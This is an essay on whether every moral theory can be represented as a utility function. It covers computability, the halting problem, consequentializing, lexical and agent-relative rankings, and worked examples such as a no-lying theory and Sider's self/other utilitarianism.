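# Can every moral theory be represented as a utility function? Computability and expressibility of moral systems

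## Moral theories, utility functions and computability: the terms of the question

In ethics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every option or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. It represents a morality when choosing the highest number gives exactly that morality's verdicts. One claim is that any morality that is computable and finitely expressible can be represented this way. A companion argument for setting aside the remaining moralities is that if no program could work out what a moral system permits, other agents could not use that system, so an ethics meant for use loses little by ignoring it.

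The claim developed alongside an older dispute over consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act is right if and only if its outcome is best. Critics object that consequentialism leaves out rights, duties and promises. Some consequentialists reply by including those things when they rank outcomes. Philosophers call this consequentializing a theory, which means constructing a ranking of outcomes that, when maximised, gives the same verdicts as a theory not stated in terms of outcomes. An online post, *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, makes a claim close to the one about computable moralities, but without involving computability. It credits Peterson with a limited demonstration in 2009.

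### An example: the no-lying theory

Suppose a moral theory has two rules: never lie, and otherwise help as many people as possible. Someone who holds it has three options. A lie would save five people, the truth would save one, and silence would save nobody. (Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, uses almost the same three choices to illustrate what an agent's options are.) This theory requires the truth, because it forbids the lie and the truth saves more people than silence does. A theory that only counted lives would require the lie.

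The ban on lying has lexical priority over helping, meaning it outranks helping no matter how many people a lie would save. It is also agent-relative because it gives different agents different aims. Each person's aim is to avoid lying themselves, not to reduce the total number of lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a parallel example in which, according to common opinion, Abe may not break his promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although two broken promises are worse than one.

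### Moral theories as functions

To ask whether a utility function can reproduce a moral theory, one first needs an exact account of what there is to reproduce. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, supplies one. A choice situation, in his model, is a pair: an agent, and a finite, non-empty set of possible worlds, each the outcome of one act open to that agent. A "rightness function" R takes each choice situation and returns the alternatives that are right. Everything else in the set is wrong. For the no-lying theory and the three options above,

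R(lie, truth, silence) = {truth}.

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) uses the same device. If R returns the whole set, every option is permissible. If it returns a single option, that option is required. If it returns nothing, the agent faces a moral dilemma and will act wrongly whatever they do. The no-lying theory would have this result if every available option were a lie, since its ban has no exceptions.

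R records only a theory's verdicts, which Dietrich and List call its deontic content. They stress that a theory usually goes beyond these verdicts, because it also explains why the permitted acts are permitted. Two theories can therefore have the same R and still disagree about why acts are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a utilitarian who thinks that acts are right because of their outcomes, and a believer who thinks that the same acts are right because God wills people to maximise pleasure over pain.

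Some ethical views have no R. One commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* points out that certain forms of virtue ethics are about what a good person or a good life is, and may not recommend any act over another. The essay *arguments for moral indefinability* also allows for gaps, treating an ethical theory as a procedure that may endorse a moral claim, reject it, or do neither, even where the choice matters. R cannot represent "neither", so the model covers only moralities that give a definite verdict on every option in every situation they address.

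The word "outcome" also has a narrow and a broad reading. Utilitarians tend to use the narrow one, which counts only what an act causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the broad reading is now standard. It counts everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. The no-lying theory can be put in terms of outcomes only on the broad reading. Suppose a lie and a true statement would each save five people and have the same effects on everything else. Their outcomes are the same on the narrow reading, so no ranking of outcomes could separate them, but on the broad reading only one outcome contains a lie. Brown uses the broadest reading, in which outcomes are entire possible worlds, and assumes that each act would result in exactly one world.

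### Utility functions

*A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* defines a utility function as a function that assigns a real number to each possible outcome. A higher number means a more desirable outcome. In a moral setting, "more desirable" means better according to the moral theory. The two utility functions below both fit the no-lying theory in the example.

| Option | People saved | Function A | Function B |
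|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Lie | 5 | 0 | −3 |

Under either function, an agent that chooses the option with the highest number will tell the truth, or stay silent if telling the truth becomes impossible, as the theory requires. As long as the agent knows which outcome each act will have, the two functions are interchangeable because they put the options in the same order. A utility function is called ordinal when only the order of its values matters.

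When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Decision theorists evaluate a gamble by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a fourth option has an even chance of ending in the "truth" outcome or the "lie" outcome. Function A gives it (2 + 0)/2 = 1, which ties with silence. Function B gives it (100 − 3)/2 = 48.5, far above silence at 7. The two functions disagree about the gamble even though they rank the certain outcomes in the same order. Preferences over gambles can be represented by expected utility only if they meet certain conditions, the axioms of expected utility. Even with a utility function, the expected utility may be undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that is uncertain about its environment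 and whose hypotheses include all computable functions. De Blanc shows that under some further assumptions, one of which he admits may not be plausible, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined.

The claim that a moral theory has a utility function can mean that some ordering of options reproduces the theory's verdicts when outcomes are certain. It can also mean, more ambitiously, that some assignment of numbers to outcomes, averaged by probability, reproduces its verdicts about risk as well. An argument for the first claim does not establish the second.

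Accepting either claim does not make someone a utilitarian. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the balance of pleasure over pain for everyone concerned, and calls this balance "utility". In decision theory, the word refers only to the number a utility function assigns. Ethical egoism, which ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent, has a utility function too. Brown describes consequentialism as a genus whose species are particular theories, each with its own account of the good, and he cites Peter Railton's list of candidate goods: happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty. Functions A and B do not measure happiness, and both rank the act that saves the most lives last. The two senses of "utility" are easy to confuse. In *Does the Utility Function Halt?*, an online discussion of whether a program could compute the moral value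 of a state of the universe, one participant proposes to discover the utility function by watching what an agent does in different universes. Another objects that utilitarianism's moral utility function need not be any agent's decision-theoretic utility function, unless a morally perfect agent is available.

### Computable and finitely expressible

A function is computable if some program gives the right answer for every input after finitely many steps. The no-lying theory is computable if the description of each choice lists the options, marks those that are lies, and gives the number of people each would help. A program can then discard the lies and return the remaining options that would help the most people. If every option is a lie, it returns the empty set.

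Much of the moral reasoning happens in writing the description, when somebody has to decide whether a misleading half-truth is a lie and predict how many people each act would help. A program can only read a finite description, which is hard to reconcile with outcomes as large as Brown's. One participant in *Does the Utility Function Halt?* notes that if states of the universe cannot be written as finite strings of symbols, utility functions over them may be nowhere near computable. Some people still think a utility function should take whole physical configurations of the universe as its inputs and be computable, a view that *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* sets out and argues against.

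Computability in this sense also sets no time limit, so a program that needs a billion years still counts. *On the computational complexity of ethics* examines the resources that moral reasoning takes and finds that most of the problems posed by normative frameworks have tractability issues, meaning they may not be solvable with realistic time and knowledge.

A morality is finitely expressible if some finite text fixes all its verdicts, whether or not a program can work out what the text implies. The no-lying theory, for example, can be stated in ten words. Every program is a finite text, so every computable morality is finitely expressible, and "computable and finitely expressible" is equivalent to "computable". However, not every finitely expressible morality is computable, and the standard way to show this is the halting problem.

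Some programs eventually halt, and others run for ever. Running a program will reveal that it halts, if it does, but a program that is still going after a year may halt tomorrow or never. Alan Turing proved that no general test can determine whether a program will halt. Suppose there were a program H that took the text of any program, together with an input, and always correctly output whether that program would halt on that input. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops endlessly if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "does not halt". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist. There is also no such test for programs that take no input, since a programmer can always write the input into the program.

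If all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a morality can consist of a single principle: act *n* is permitted if and only if program *n* halts. (Doing nothing is always permitted, so no dilemmas arise.) This principle settles every case, but no program can deliver all the verdicts, because such a program would solve the halting problem. Although nobody holds this morality, it shows that a rule can be definite even when no method can apply it to every case. A participant in *Does the Utility Function Halt?* gives the same example in the form of a utility function: the possible universes are numbered, and those whose number describes a halting program have a utility of 1, while the others have a utility of 0. So a rule that no program can compute may still be a utility function. Including computability in the central claim therefore needs another justification, and the argument about use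 is the obvious candidate.

Some moral rules, unlike the halting morality, cannot be stated in any finite text. Finite texts in a fixed alphabet can be listed, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, so there are only countably many of them, as many as there are whole numbers. But no list can contain every way of assigning "permitted" or "forbidden" to infinitely many cases. Given any list of such assignments, reversing what the first gives for case 1, what the second gives for case 2, and so on produces a new assignment that differs from every one on the list in at least one case. There are therefore uncountably many assignments, and almost all of them have no finite expression.

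This counting argument proves less about ethics than it may seem to. It gives no example of an inexpressible morality, and cannot, because specifying one would express it in a finite text. It also does not show that any morality people actually hold is inexpressible. Finally, the argument requires infinitely many cases. If there are only finitely many, any set of verdicts is computable because, as the same online discussion notes, a program can contain a table of the answers. Such a table would be a finite text, but it might run to billions of lines with no pattern, and few philosophers would call it a set of principles. When philosophers describe morality as uncodifiable, they mean that no finite set of general principles captures it, so a morality could be uncodifiable even if a table listed all its verdicts.

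### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method an agent uses to decide what to do. Brown, who treats consequentialism as a criterion, gives the example of getting to sleep, which people do less well when they aim at it. Maximising the good may be similar, in which case a consequentialist can recommend rules of thumb. One commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* reasons about consequences when calm to devise rules, then follows them in the heat of the moment. Another replies that this concerns heuristics, while Peterson's result concerns the underlying theory.

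The central claim is also about criteria. If a utility function represents the no-lying theory, it does not follow that an honest person does or should consult numbers before speaking. The companion argument, that other agents cannot use an uncomputable moral system, is about procedures. The halting morality could in principle be a criterion of rightness, although no agent could apply it to every case.

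There are three views on whether every moral theory can be represented as a utility function. The first is that every computable morality has a utility function and that agents have no use for uncomputable ones. Consequentializers set computability aside and hold that every plausible moral theory can be restated as an instruction to maximise value. The third view, which opposes both, is that morality cannot be written down in finite rules. *Arguments for moral indefinability* takes a similar position, arguing that no theory could resolve all moral dilemmas acceptably while staying simple, precise and non-arbitrary. The disputed points are whether one ranking of outcomes can reproduce a theory's verdicts, whether an absolute rule such as the ban on lying can have an expected utility, whether anyone can use an uncomputable moral system, whether it is irrational to have a morality without a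 utility function, and whether a utility function explains anything about the morality it represents.

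## The view that every computable morality has a utility function

Anyone with a program that applies a morality can turn it into a program for a utility function, and there are two ways to do this. The simpler way uses only the morality's verdicts and assigns numbers that only distinguish permitted acts from forbidden ones. The other needs a morality that ranks options from better to worse, and gives each rank its own number.

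### Scoring verdicts as 1 or 0

Suppose a program P reads a description of a choice situation and of one option in it. P always halts, and its output is either "permitted" or "forbidden". The utility function is then

U(situation, option) = 1 if P outputs "permitted", and 0 if P outputs "forbidden".

A program for U runs P and converts its answer to 1 or 0. It halts because P halts, so U is computable. U also represents the morality, because in any situation with at least one permitted option, the highest score is 1 and the options with that score are exactly the permitted ones. The proof fails only for moral dilemmas, where every option ties for the highest score at 0 although the morality forbids them all.

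One commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* requires only that the theory have a best action in each context. A utility function can then assign that action a higher number than the rest. Another commenter describes the 1/0 function, which assigns 1 to what an agent wants to do and 0 to what it doesn't, and calls the result "as true as it is irrelevant".

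The proof does not depend on the content of the morality. The rules can be absolute or full of exceptions, and they may or may not refer to consequences. A code that forbids lying on weekdays and requires it on Sundays has a 1/0 function if a program can determine what day it is and whether a statement is a lie.

A drawback of this generality is that an option's score can depend on the other options available. Under the no-lying theory, silence scores 0 when the agent could save someone by telling the truth, but 1 when the only alternative is a lie. U can be a function of outcomes only if the description of an outcome includes the options the agent rejected. U also has only two levels. When the agent can tell the truth, silence and lying both score 0, even though the theory prefers silence when those are the only two options. A commenter on the same post makes a similar complaint about the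 reverse translation, from consequentialism into rules. Consequentialists usually have a notion of degree, which is lost when acts are sorted into right and wrong.

### Turning a ranking into numbers

A morality that ranks options allows a finer utility function, in which an option's number doesn't depend on which other options are available. The method comes from an argument by the mathematician Georg Cantor about orderings of countable sets. It requires a program that compares any two options and outputs "better", "worse" or "tied". The ranking must be complete, meaning that one of these three answers is correct for every pair. It must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

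Every option has a finite description, so a program can list them all, starting with the shortest descriptions. It then works down the list and gives each option a fraction. The option at the top gets 0. The program compares each later option with every option above it on the list and follows one of these rules:

- If the new option ties with an earlier one, it gets the same number.
- If it is better than all the earlier ones, it gets the highest number so far plus 1.
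- If it is worse than all the earlier ones, it gets the lowest number so far minus 1.
- If it falls between two neighbours in the ranking, it gets the midpoint of their numbers.

The table below applies these rules to the no-lying theory. Silence counts as an honest act that saves nobody. The theory does not rank lies against each other, so the example assumes that lies are better when they save more people.

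| Option, in order of listing | Place in the ranking so far | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent, saving 0 | Only option | 0 |
| Lie, saving 5 | Worst | −1 |
| Tell the truth, saving 1 | Best | 1 |
| Lie, saving 2 | Worst | −2 |
| Lie, saving 3 | Between the two other lies | −1.5 |
| Tell the truth, saving 10 | Best | 2 |
| Tell a different truth, saving 1 | Tied with the other truth that saves 1 | 1 |

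Each step halts. For example, numbering the hundredth option takes at most 99 comparisons, all of which halt, and then one piece of arithmetic. To number a particular option, the program lists the options in order, numbering each one, until it reaches the one it needs. This takes finitely many steps because only finitely many texts are no longer than that option's description.

The numbers also stay in the right order. Suppose they are in the right order so far, and the next option is better than some of the earlier options and worse than others. By transitivity, all the options below it are worse than all the options above it. There is therefore a gap between their numbers, and the midpoint, itself a fraction, lies inside that gap. If the new option ties with an earlier one, transitivity ensures that both compare in the same way with every other option. The order is therefore still correct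 after each step. Because the program never changes a number once it has assigned it, the order is correct for the whole infinite list.

It matters that the numbers are fractions, because a program can always tell which of two fractions is larger or whether they are equal. No program can do this for every pair of numbers whose digits it has to calculate one at a time, because two numbers that agree for a million decimal places may differ at the next or never differ at all.

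The method proves that a program exists, but the program would take too long to run in practice. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, it has to go through more than 10^141 shorter strings before it reaches a description of 100 characters, even if most of those strings are gibberish. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke discusses the trade-off between optimality and efficiency that such limits create for moral machines.

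### A formula for the no-lying theory

A program for a particular morality can often skip the list. For the no-lying theory, a short formula is enough:

- an honest act that saves *n* people gets *n*
- a lie that saves *n* people gets *n*/(*n* + 1) − 1.

A lie scores −1 if it saves nobody, −1/2 if it saves one person, −1/6 if it saves five and about −0.000001 if it saves a million. The score rises with every additional person but never reaches 0, the score of an honest act that helps nobody. In the original choice, the truth scores 1, silence scores 0 and the lie scores −1/6, so an agent that maximises the formula tells the truth. If telling the truth is not an option, the agent stays silent. Silence scores 0 in both cases, unlike under the 1/0 function.

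The formula can represent an absolute ban on lying with ordinary fractions, because infinitely many of them fit between −1 and 0. People often assume that such a ban requires an infinite penalty. One commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* gives lies "infinite and overriding disutility", using either a lexical ordering or the hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitely large numbers. The formula's finite penalty works as long as the agent knows which acts are lies and how many people each act will save. Under uncertainty, though, a gap of one-sixth is easy to outweigh.

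Unlike the theory, the formula ranks lies against one another. If every option is a lie, the theory forbids them all, but an agent that maximises the formula tells the lie that saves the most people. Giving every lie −1 would match the theory's verdicts equally well in all other situations. A morality can therefore have many utility functions that differ even in how they order the options, as long as the differences affect only options that are never the best available.

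### What each premise contributes

The phrase "computable and finitely expressible" includes one condition that the numbering method needs and omits two others.

Finite expression matters because a program can list options that have finite descriptions. A finite statement of the theory does not guarantee that its options have them. "Cause as little pain as possible" is a short text, but if pain varies continuously, there are uncountably many possible amounts of pain, and most have no finite description. The numbering method therefore cannot handle this theory as it stands. The theory still has a utility function, the negative of the amount of pain, but some lexical orderings of continuous quantities have none. A program can read only finite inputs, so the options of a computable morality can always be listed by a program.

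A utility function can exist even if the morality is uncomputable, as the halting morality shows. By Cantor's argument, every option still has a number, but no program can find all the numbers. If the morality is computable, so is the utility function. The reverse is also true when each choice has finitely many options, because a program that can calculate a fraction for every option can apply the morality by returning the options with the highest fraction. So, apart from dilemmas, a morality that covers finite choices is computable if and only if it has a computable utility function whose values are fractions. This holds for any set of rules because scores can depend on the whole situation.

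The slogan omits two conditions, completeness and transitivity. The 1/0 function doesn't need them, but the numbering method works only if both hold. Suppose that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The method gives A the number 0 and B the number −1. C then needs a number both below −1 and above 0, which is impossible. A program can apply this cyclic ranking as easily as any other, so computability does not rule it out.

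Someone who has a program for a theory's verdicts can build a complete ranking by offering it two options at a time, counting an option as better if it is the only one permitted, and counting the two as tied if both are permitted. But this ranking may not be transitive, because permission to choose either option does not always mean that they are equally good. For example, a theory may permit a student to become a doctor or a musician, and still permit either choice if the medical job becomes slightly better. If permission counts as a tie, music ties with both the original medical job and the better one, so it would need two different numbers.

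A commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* has never heard anyone defend a moral cycle and infers that transitive moral rankings ought to have utility functions. The inference also requires completeness, and either options that a program can list or some substitute for that condition. *Preferences and Utility*, a textbook chapter, explicitly assumes completeness and transitivity. It also assumes monotonicity, which means that a larger chance of a better outcome is preferable to a smaller one. From these it proves that if an agent prefers outcome A to B and B to C, there is a threshold probability for gambles between A and C. The agent prefers B for certain when the chance of winning A is below the threshold, and prefers the gamble when it is above. The proof uses completeness directly, because at every probability the agent must prefer the gamble,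 prefer B or be indifferent.

### Lookup tables

A morality that covers only finitely many options needs none of this machinery. Given a complete and transitive ranking of 50 options, we can assign 1 to the worst, 2 to the next worst, and so on, giving tied options the same number. A program can store these numbers in a table and look them up. In *Does the Utility Function Halt?*, a participant uses such a table to argue that, if the universe has finitely many possible states, any preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility have a computable utility function. A follow-up comment corrects this, because the probabilities in a gamble may be uncomputable. The table would still list the utility of every outcome, but no program could use it to calculate the expected utility of such a gamble. *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* examines what a computable theory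 of choice between gambles would look like.

The argument from tables applies to any morality that has to deal only with choices people could read about. No one will ever read a description of a choice that is a trillion pages long, and there are only finitely many shorter descriptions. All the morality's verdicts therefore fit in a finite table, so it is computable no matter how irregular it is. Even the halting morality is computable if it covers only programs of up to a million characters.

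However, a table can exist without anyone knowing its contents, and a morality can be computable even if nobody can identify the program that applies it. For the shortened halting morality, one of the finitely many possible tables is correct, but checking every entry would mean settling every mathematical problem that a program of that length can encode. The tables also grow quickly. If each option has 30 features that can be present or absent, the table needs more than a billion rows. So the argument establishes the claim for finite moralities, but the result may not help someone who wants to know what to do.

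### The claim about agents

The claim that every computable and finitely expressible morality has a utility function has no clear author. A similar claim about agents is easier to trace. An early version of *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) contains a short proof that any agent can be written as a utility maximiser. Suppose an agent A's behaviour is a function of everything that has happened to it and everything it has done. A history has utility 1 if every action in it is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this function always acts as A does. Tyler (2011) shared a link to a version of the paper in an online discussion group in April 2011, four months before the conference where it appeared. A reader on a web forum later noticed that a newer version leaves out the construction.

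Forum writers have since generalised the proof to claim that a utility function can model any computable agent. One argues that because universal computers can simulate one another, a utility-maximising program can simulate any computable agent, assign a utility of 1 to the action that agent would take, and perform that action. The writer extends this to humans because the physical universe may well be computable, but concedes that the argument may not apply if it isn't.

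Other participants objected that only rational agents have utility functions, because only their preferences are transitive, and that attaching payoffs to actions instead of outcomes is cheating. The defender answered that agents assign utilities to their possible actions whenever they decide what to do. Decision theorists do calculate a utility for each action, but they normally derive it from the utilities of the outcomes, whereas Dewey's function assigns utilities to actions directly. This difference largely disappears on the broad reading of "outcome", which includes the act itself.

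A critic also described an agent with the possible outputs A, B and C and argued that no assignment of utilities to these outputs would reproduce its behaviour. The defender replied that the function should also take the agent's past experience into account, since otherwise even someone who wants a jam sandwich after eating a peanut butter one would have no utility function. Plinthist, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, uses the same idea to deal with cycles. An agent that moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A appears to have cyclic preferences, and no ranking of the three places explains its behaviour. But a utility function over complete histories can assign higher utility to those in which the agent always leaves A for B, B for C and C for A. This function satisfies transitivity because it ranks histories rather than places.

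The defence of cycles extends the claim to moralities that seem to violate transitivity. A theory whose verdicts run in a circle can have a utility function if each option's description includes enough of the situation, as the descriptions used by the 1/0 function already do. The function will be at least as complicated as the morality, since it contains a program for that morality. The essay *Fake Utility Functions* warns against expecting human morality to compress into a simple utility function, arguing that only a person's morality reliably regenerates all the decisions it would lead to.

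Dewey's proof also needs some changes to apply to moralities rather than agents. An agent does exactly one thing at a time, whereas a morality may permit several acts or none. People also break moral rules, but an agent cannot break a rule that tells it to do whatever it would do. If a function gives 1 only to histories with no wrong acts, someone who lied once as a child will score 0 whatever they do later, so the function gives them no guidance. The 1/0 function avoids this problem by scoring each choice separately.

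Some writers apply the idea directly to ethics. A contributor to *Ethical frameworks are isomorphic*, an online discussion of whether the main ethical theories are equivalent, accepts that a utility function can represent someone who abhors murder as a matter of duty by giving a large negative value to that person's committing murder. The contributor finds this "kludgy", because consequentialists who call murder bad mean that it is bad whoever commits it. *Morality is not about willpower* goes further and treats a person's ethics as part of their utility function. It compares ethical behaviour to losing weight, which it says people manage when they want it enough. The proofs do not support this claim about what motivates people. If a habitual liar believes in the no-lying theory, a 1/0 function built from the liar's conduct would give many lies a 1, while a function built from the theory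 would give every lie a 0.

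## The view that every plausible moral theory can be restated as maximising value

Consequentializers start with the considerations that a theory counts for or against an act, and use them to rank outcomes. They do not need a program that delivers the theory's verdicts, which is where the arguments about computable moralities begin. Many of them want a ranking that a person could sincerely accept, so they care what goes into it.

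### The recipe

Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, traces the method to a 1993 paper by the philosopher James Dreier, who proposed building the features of an action that are relevant under a theory into the action's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the consequentialist counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, generalises this by ranking outcomes according to whatever makes acts right or wrong under the theory.

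The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the recipe to a religious theory on which acts are right when they accord with God's will, and God wills people to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above outcomes in which the agent breaks one. Both theories forbid lying and murder, but in the counterpart lying is wrong because outcomes in which the agent lies rank low, not because lying goes against God's will.

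Parts of the recipe are much older than Dreier's paper. In 1861 John Stuart Mill answered the charge that utilitarianism was a doctrine fit for swine by ranking intellectual pleasures above any quantity of bodily ones. G. E. Moore added goods other than pleasure in 1903, and in 1948 A. C. Ewing called breaking a promise intrinsically bad. Amartya Sen argued in 1982 that violating someone's rights makes a state of affairs worse in itself, even if it makes nobody less happy. According to Baumann, Dreier credited Sen and John Broome, among others, and said that his own treatment differed from Broome's only in how widely he applied it.

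The recipe identifies the relevant features but not their weights. A more general procedure, which philosophers call the Footian Procedure after Philippa Foot, copies the weights from the theory. It ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. If some acts are morally better than others under the theory, the procedure ranks their outcomes in the same order and by the same degree. The verdicts must then match, because the ranking of outcomes copies the theory's ranking of acts. The procedure works only if a ranking of outcomes can have the same structure as the theory's ranking of acts, which Brown disputes for some theories.

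Dreier and Portmore both defend the thesis that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, and Jennie Louise argued for a similar conclusion in 2004. Different theories can have different counterparts, but each counterpart's verdicts must match the original theory's in every possible world. A utilitarian and a strict promise-keeper might agree about every promise anyone has actually made, if keeping those promises always happened to produce the best results, but they would still disagree about a world in which it did not.

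Because the thesis covers only plausible theories, some counterexamples don't count against it. Dreier regards theories that sometimes forbid every available act as implausible, so he doesn't have to restate them as maximising value. Baumann points out that if consequentializers dismiss too many theories as implausible, their thesis becomes uninteresting. Some critics deny the thesis even for standard theories. Hurley (2022), in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, argues that neither Aristotelian virtue ethics nor Kantian ethics has a substantive consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts.

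### Making the act part of its outcome

A ranking of outcomes can penalise a lie only if the lie is part of the outcome. One way to include it is to broaden the idea of causation. In 1966 Andrew Oldenquist argued that lying is a consequence of speaking in a certain way, and that speaking is a consequence of intentions and bodily movements. On this account, people cause almost everything they do. John Atwell objected three years later that cheating in an exam may consist of writing answers on cards and then looking at them, but is not identical to either event or to the sequence.

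Most consequentializers now prefer Dreier's account, on which "I have told a lie" is a constitutive consequence of lying. It is true because of the lie, though the lie does not cause it. Dreier compares someone practising a badminton serve. The practice may cause better fitness and a more accurate serve, but the player may also value practising as part of a good life. Similarly, if someone promises to return a library book and goes to the Caribbean instead, the broken promise is part of the outcome even if the library never notices. (Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, uses this example.)

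On this broad reading of "outcome", a consequentialist can say that breaking a promise is wrong even when keeping it would make people equally happy. But she cannot explain why Abe must keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, since an agent who minimises broken promises would break it.

### Giving each agent a ranking

Making Abe's promise count for more than the other two would produce the right verdict for Abe but the wrong one for Bert. If Bert could save Abe's promise by breaking his own, the extra weight on Abe's promise would require him to do so. But the theory requires each of them to keep his own promise, so each promise would have to outweigh the other.

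Consequentializers solve the problem by giving each agent a separate ranking. For example, each person's ranking might deduct 100 points for every promise that person breaks and 1 point for every promise someone else breaks.

| Outcome | Abe's ranking | Bert's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Abe keeps his promise; Bert and Carl break theirs | −2 | −101 |
| Abe breaks his promise; Bert and Carl keep theirs | −100 | −1 |

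Abe should keep his promise because he ranks the first outcome higher. Bert ranks the second outcome higher, but this does not commit him to breaking a promise for Abe's sake, since he would lose 100 points to save 1. Because the weight of 100 is finite, the rule can be outweighed, and Abe would break his promise to prevent 101 others from being broken. An absolute rule needs either a bounded formula, like the one for the no-lying theory, or lexical priority.

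An outcome can be better relative to Abe without being better for him. Keeping the promise may cost Abe money and bring him no satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual justification, that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises but not for Bert's or Carl's. A bystander has no such reason to prefer the outcome in which two promises are broken.

An agent's ranking may also have to change over time. Under the scoring above, Abe should break one promise today if that would stop him from breaking two next week, because −100 is better than −200. Many deontological theories forbid this as well. A commenter on Portmore, in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, gives a more extreme case in which an oracle tells you you will murder five people unless you murder one now. The consequentializer can give more weight to what the agent does at the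 moment of choice, but the commenter doubts that the resulting theory is plausible.

A commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* similarly objects that an agent who puts infinite weight on not lying now will need a new utility function at the next moment, with infinite weight on not lying then. Another commenter replies that one function could assign minus infinity to every history in which the agent ever lies. This function would never recommend a lie as long as the agent could always be certain of avoiding one. But if some future lie were unavoidable, every option would score minus infinity, and the function would give no guidance about what to do today.

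These devices require a utility function that takes the agent, and perhaps the time, as inputs along with the outcome, because no single ordering of possible worlds determines what everyone should do. The same function can still apply to everybody, just as "keep your own promises" is one rule that gives Abe and Bert different aims.

### Two rankings for optional sacrifice

Most people also think we may sometimes put ourselves first, or make sacrifices that do more harm than good overall. Suppose you have a severe headache, a stranger has a mild one, and you own the last aspirin. Taking it yourself would relieve more pain, but most people think you may give it away. A theory that requires you to bring about the best outcome would forbid you to do so.

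Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism permits you to give someone else an aspirin that would do you more good. It ranks acts by the total good and separately by the good of everyone except the agent, and an act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Taking the aspirin yourself ranks higher on the first and giving it away ranks higher on the second, so you may do either.

The theory fails in a case where the selfish option is worse overall. You have two painkillers and need both to relieve your moderate pain, because you have built up a tolerance. Two strangers are in equal pain and need only one each. Intuitively, you may keep the painkillers, but giving them away is better on both of Sider's rankings. Schefflerian utilitarianism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, handles this case by replacing the total good with a total that counts the agent's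 own utility ten times. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Ranking | Take both tablets | Give one to each stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for others | 0 | 2 |
| Total utility | 1 | 2 |
| Total with your utility counted ten times | 10 | 2 |

Sider's theory uses the first two rows, and giving wins on both. Schefflerian utilitarianism uses the first and third. Giving wins on utility for others but taking wins on the weighted total, so both are permitted because neither loses on both rankings. Flushing the tablets away would be wrong, since giving them away beats it on both. You would also have to give the tablets away if two could relieve eleven strangers, because giving would then win on both rankings with a score of 11.

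The encyclopedia acknowledges that the multiplier of ten is arbitrary, and that adding a second ranking only to avoid unwelcome verdicts looks ad hoc. The theory also poses a problem for the claim about utility functions, because it has two functions and requires only that no alternative beat the chosen option on both, which is different from maximising either one. Counting the two permitted options as tied would not produce a single ranking either. Taking the tablets would tie both with relieving two strangers and with relieving three, which is the same problem as in the student's choice between medicine and music. Only something like the 1/0 function can record these verdicts.

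### Why anyone would want this

Utilitarianism has implications that few people accept. It would permit torturing or killing an innocent person to slightly increase total happiness, and would require people to give up their lives for a slight gain to others. Yet even its critics feel its appeal, which Foot traced to the thought that it is never right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. She tried to undermine this thought by arguing that people have no idea of the best outcome independent of what justice permits. Consequentializers want to keep the thought while avoiding utilitarianism's verdicts.

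Moving to agent-relative rankings changes the idea they are meant to preserve. When Abe keeps his promise, he prefers an outcome that is worse from a neutral point of view. Dreier replies that such preferences can be appropriate. For example, I may prefer my children's safety to that of your children, and you may prefer the reverse. On Portmore's version, the appealing idea is that an agent may always bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer. Utilitarians and egoists can both accept this, since they disagree only about what people should prefer. Mark Schroeder objected to an earlier version, stated in terms of what is "better relative to" someone, because this is a technical notion about which people have no prior intuitions. What people ought to prefer is a more familiar notion, so Portmore's version avoids at least that objection.

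Another argument starts from the nature of action. If every intentional act aims at making the world go a certain way, then reasons for acting plausibly come from reasons for wanting the world to go that way. The aim can be the act itself, as when someone runs just to run.

People who hold the view for these reasons cannot use the Footian Procedure, because it may force them to accept preferences they find absurd. Suppose a theory says that I should turn my daughter in to the police, but it seems clear that I should prefer the outcome in which I don't. The procedure reverses that preference. Portmore instead recommends adjusting judgements about both acts and preferences until they cohere, even if the finished theory no longer matches the original on every verdict. This makes the ranking more credible but gives up the guarantee of equivalence. Other consequentializers keep the procedure because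 they want to apply decision theory to duties or to show that the two kinds of theory differ only in notation.

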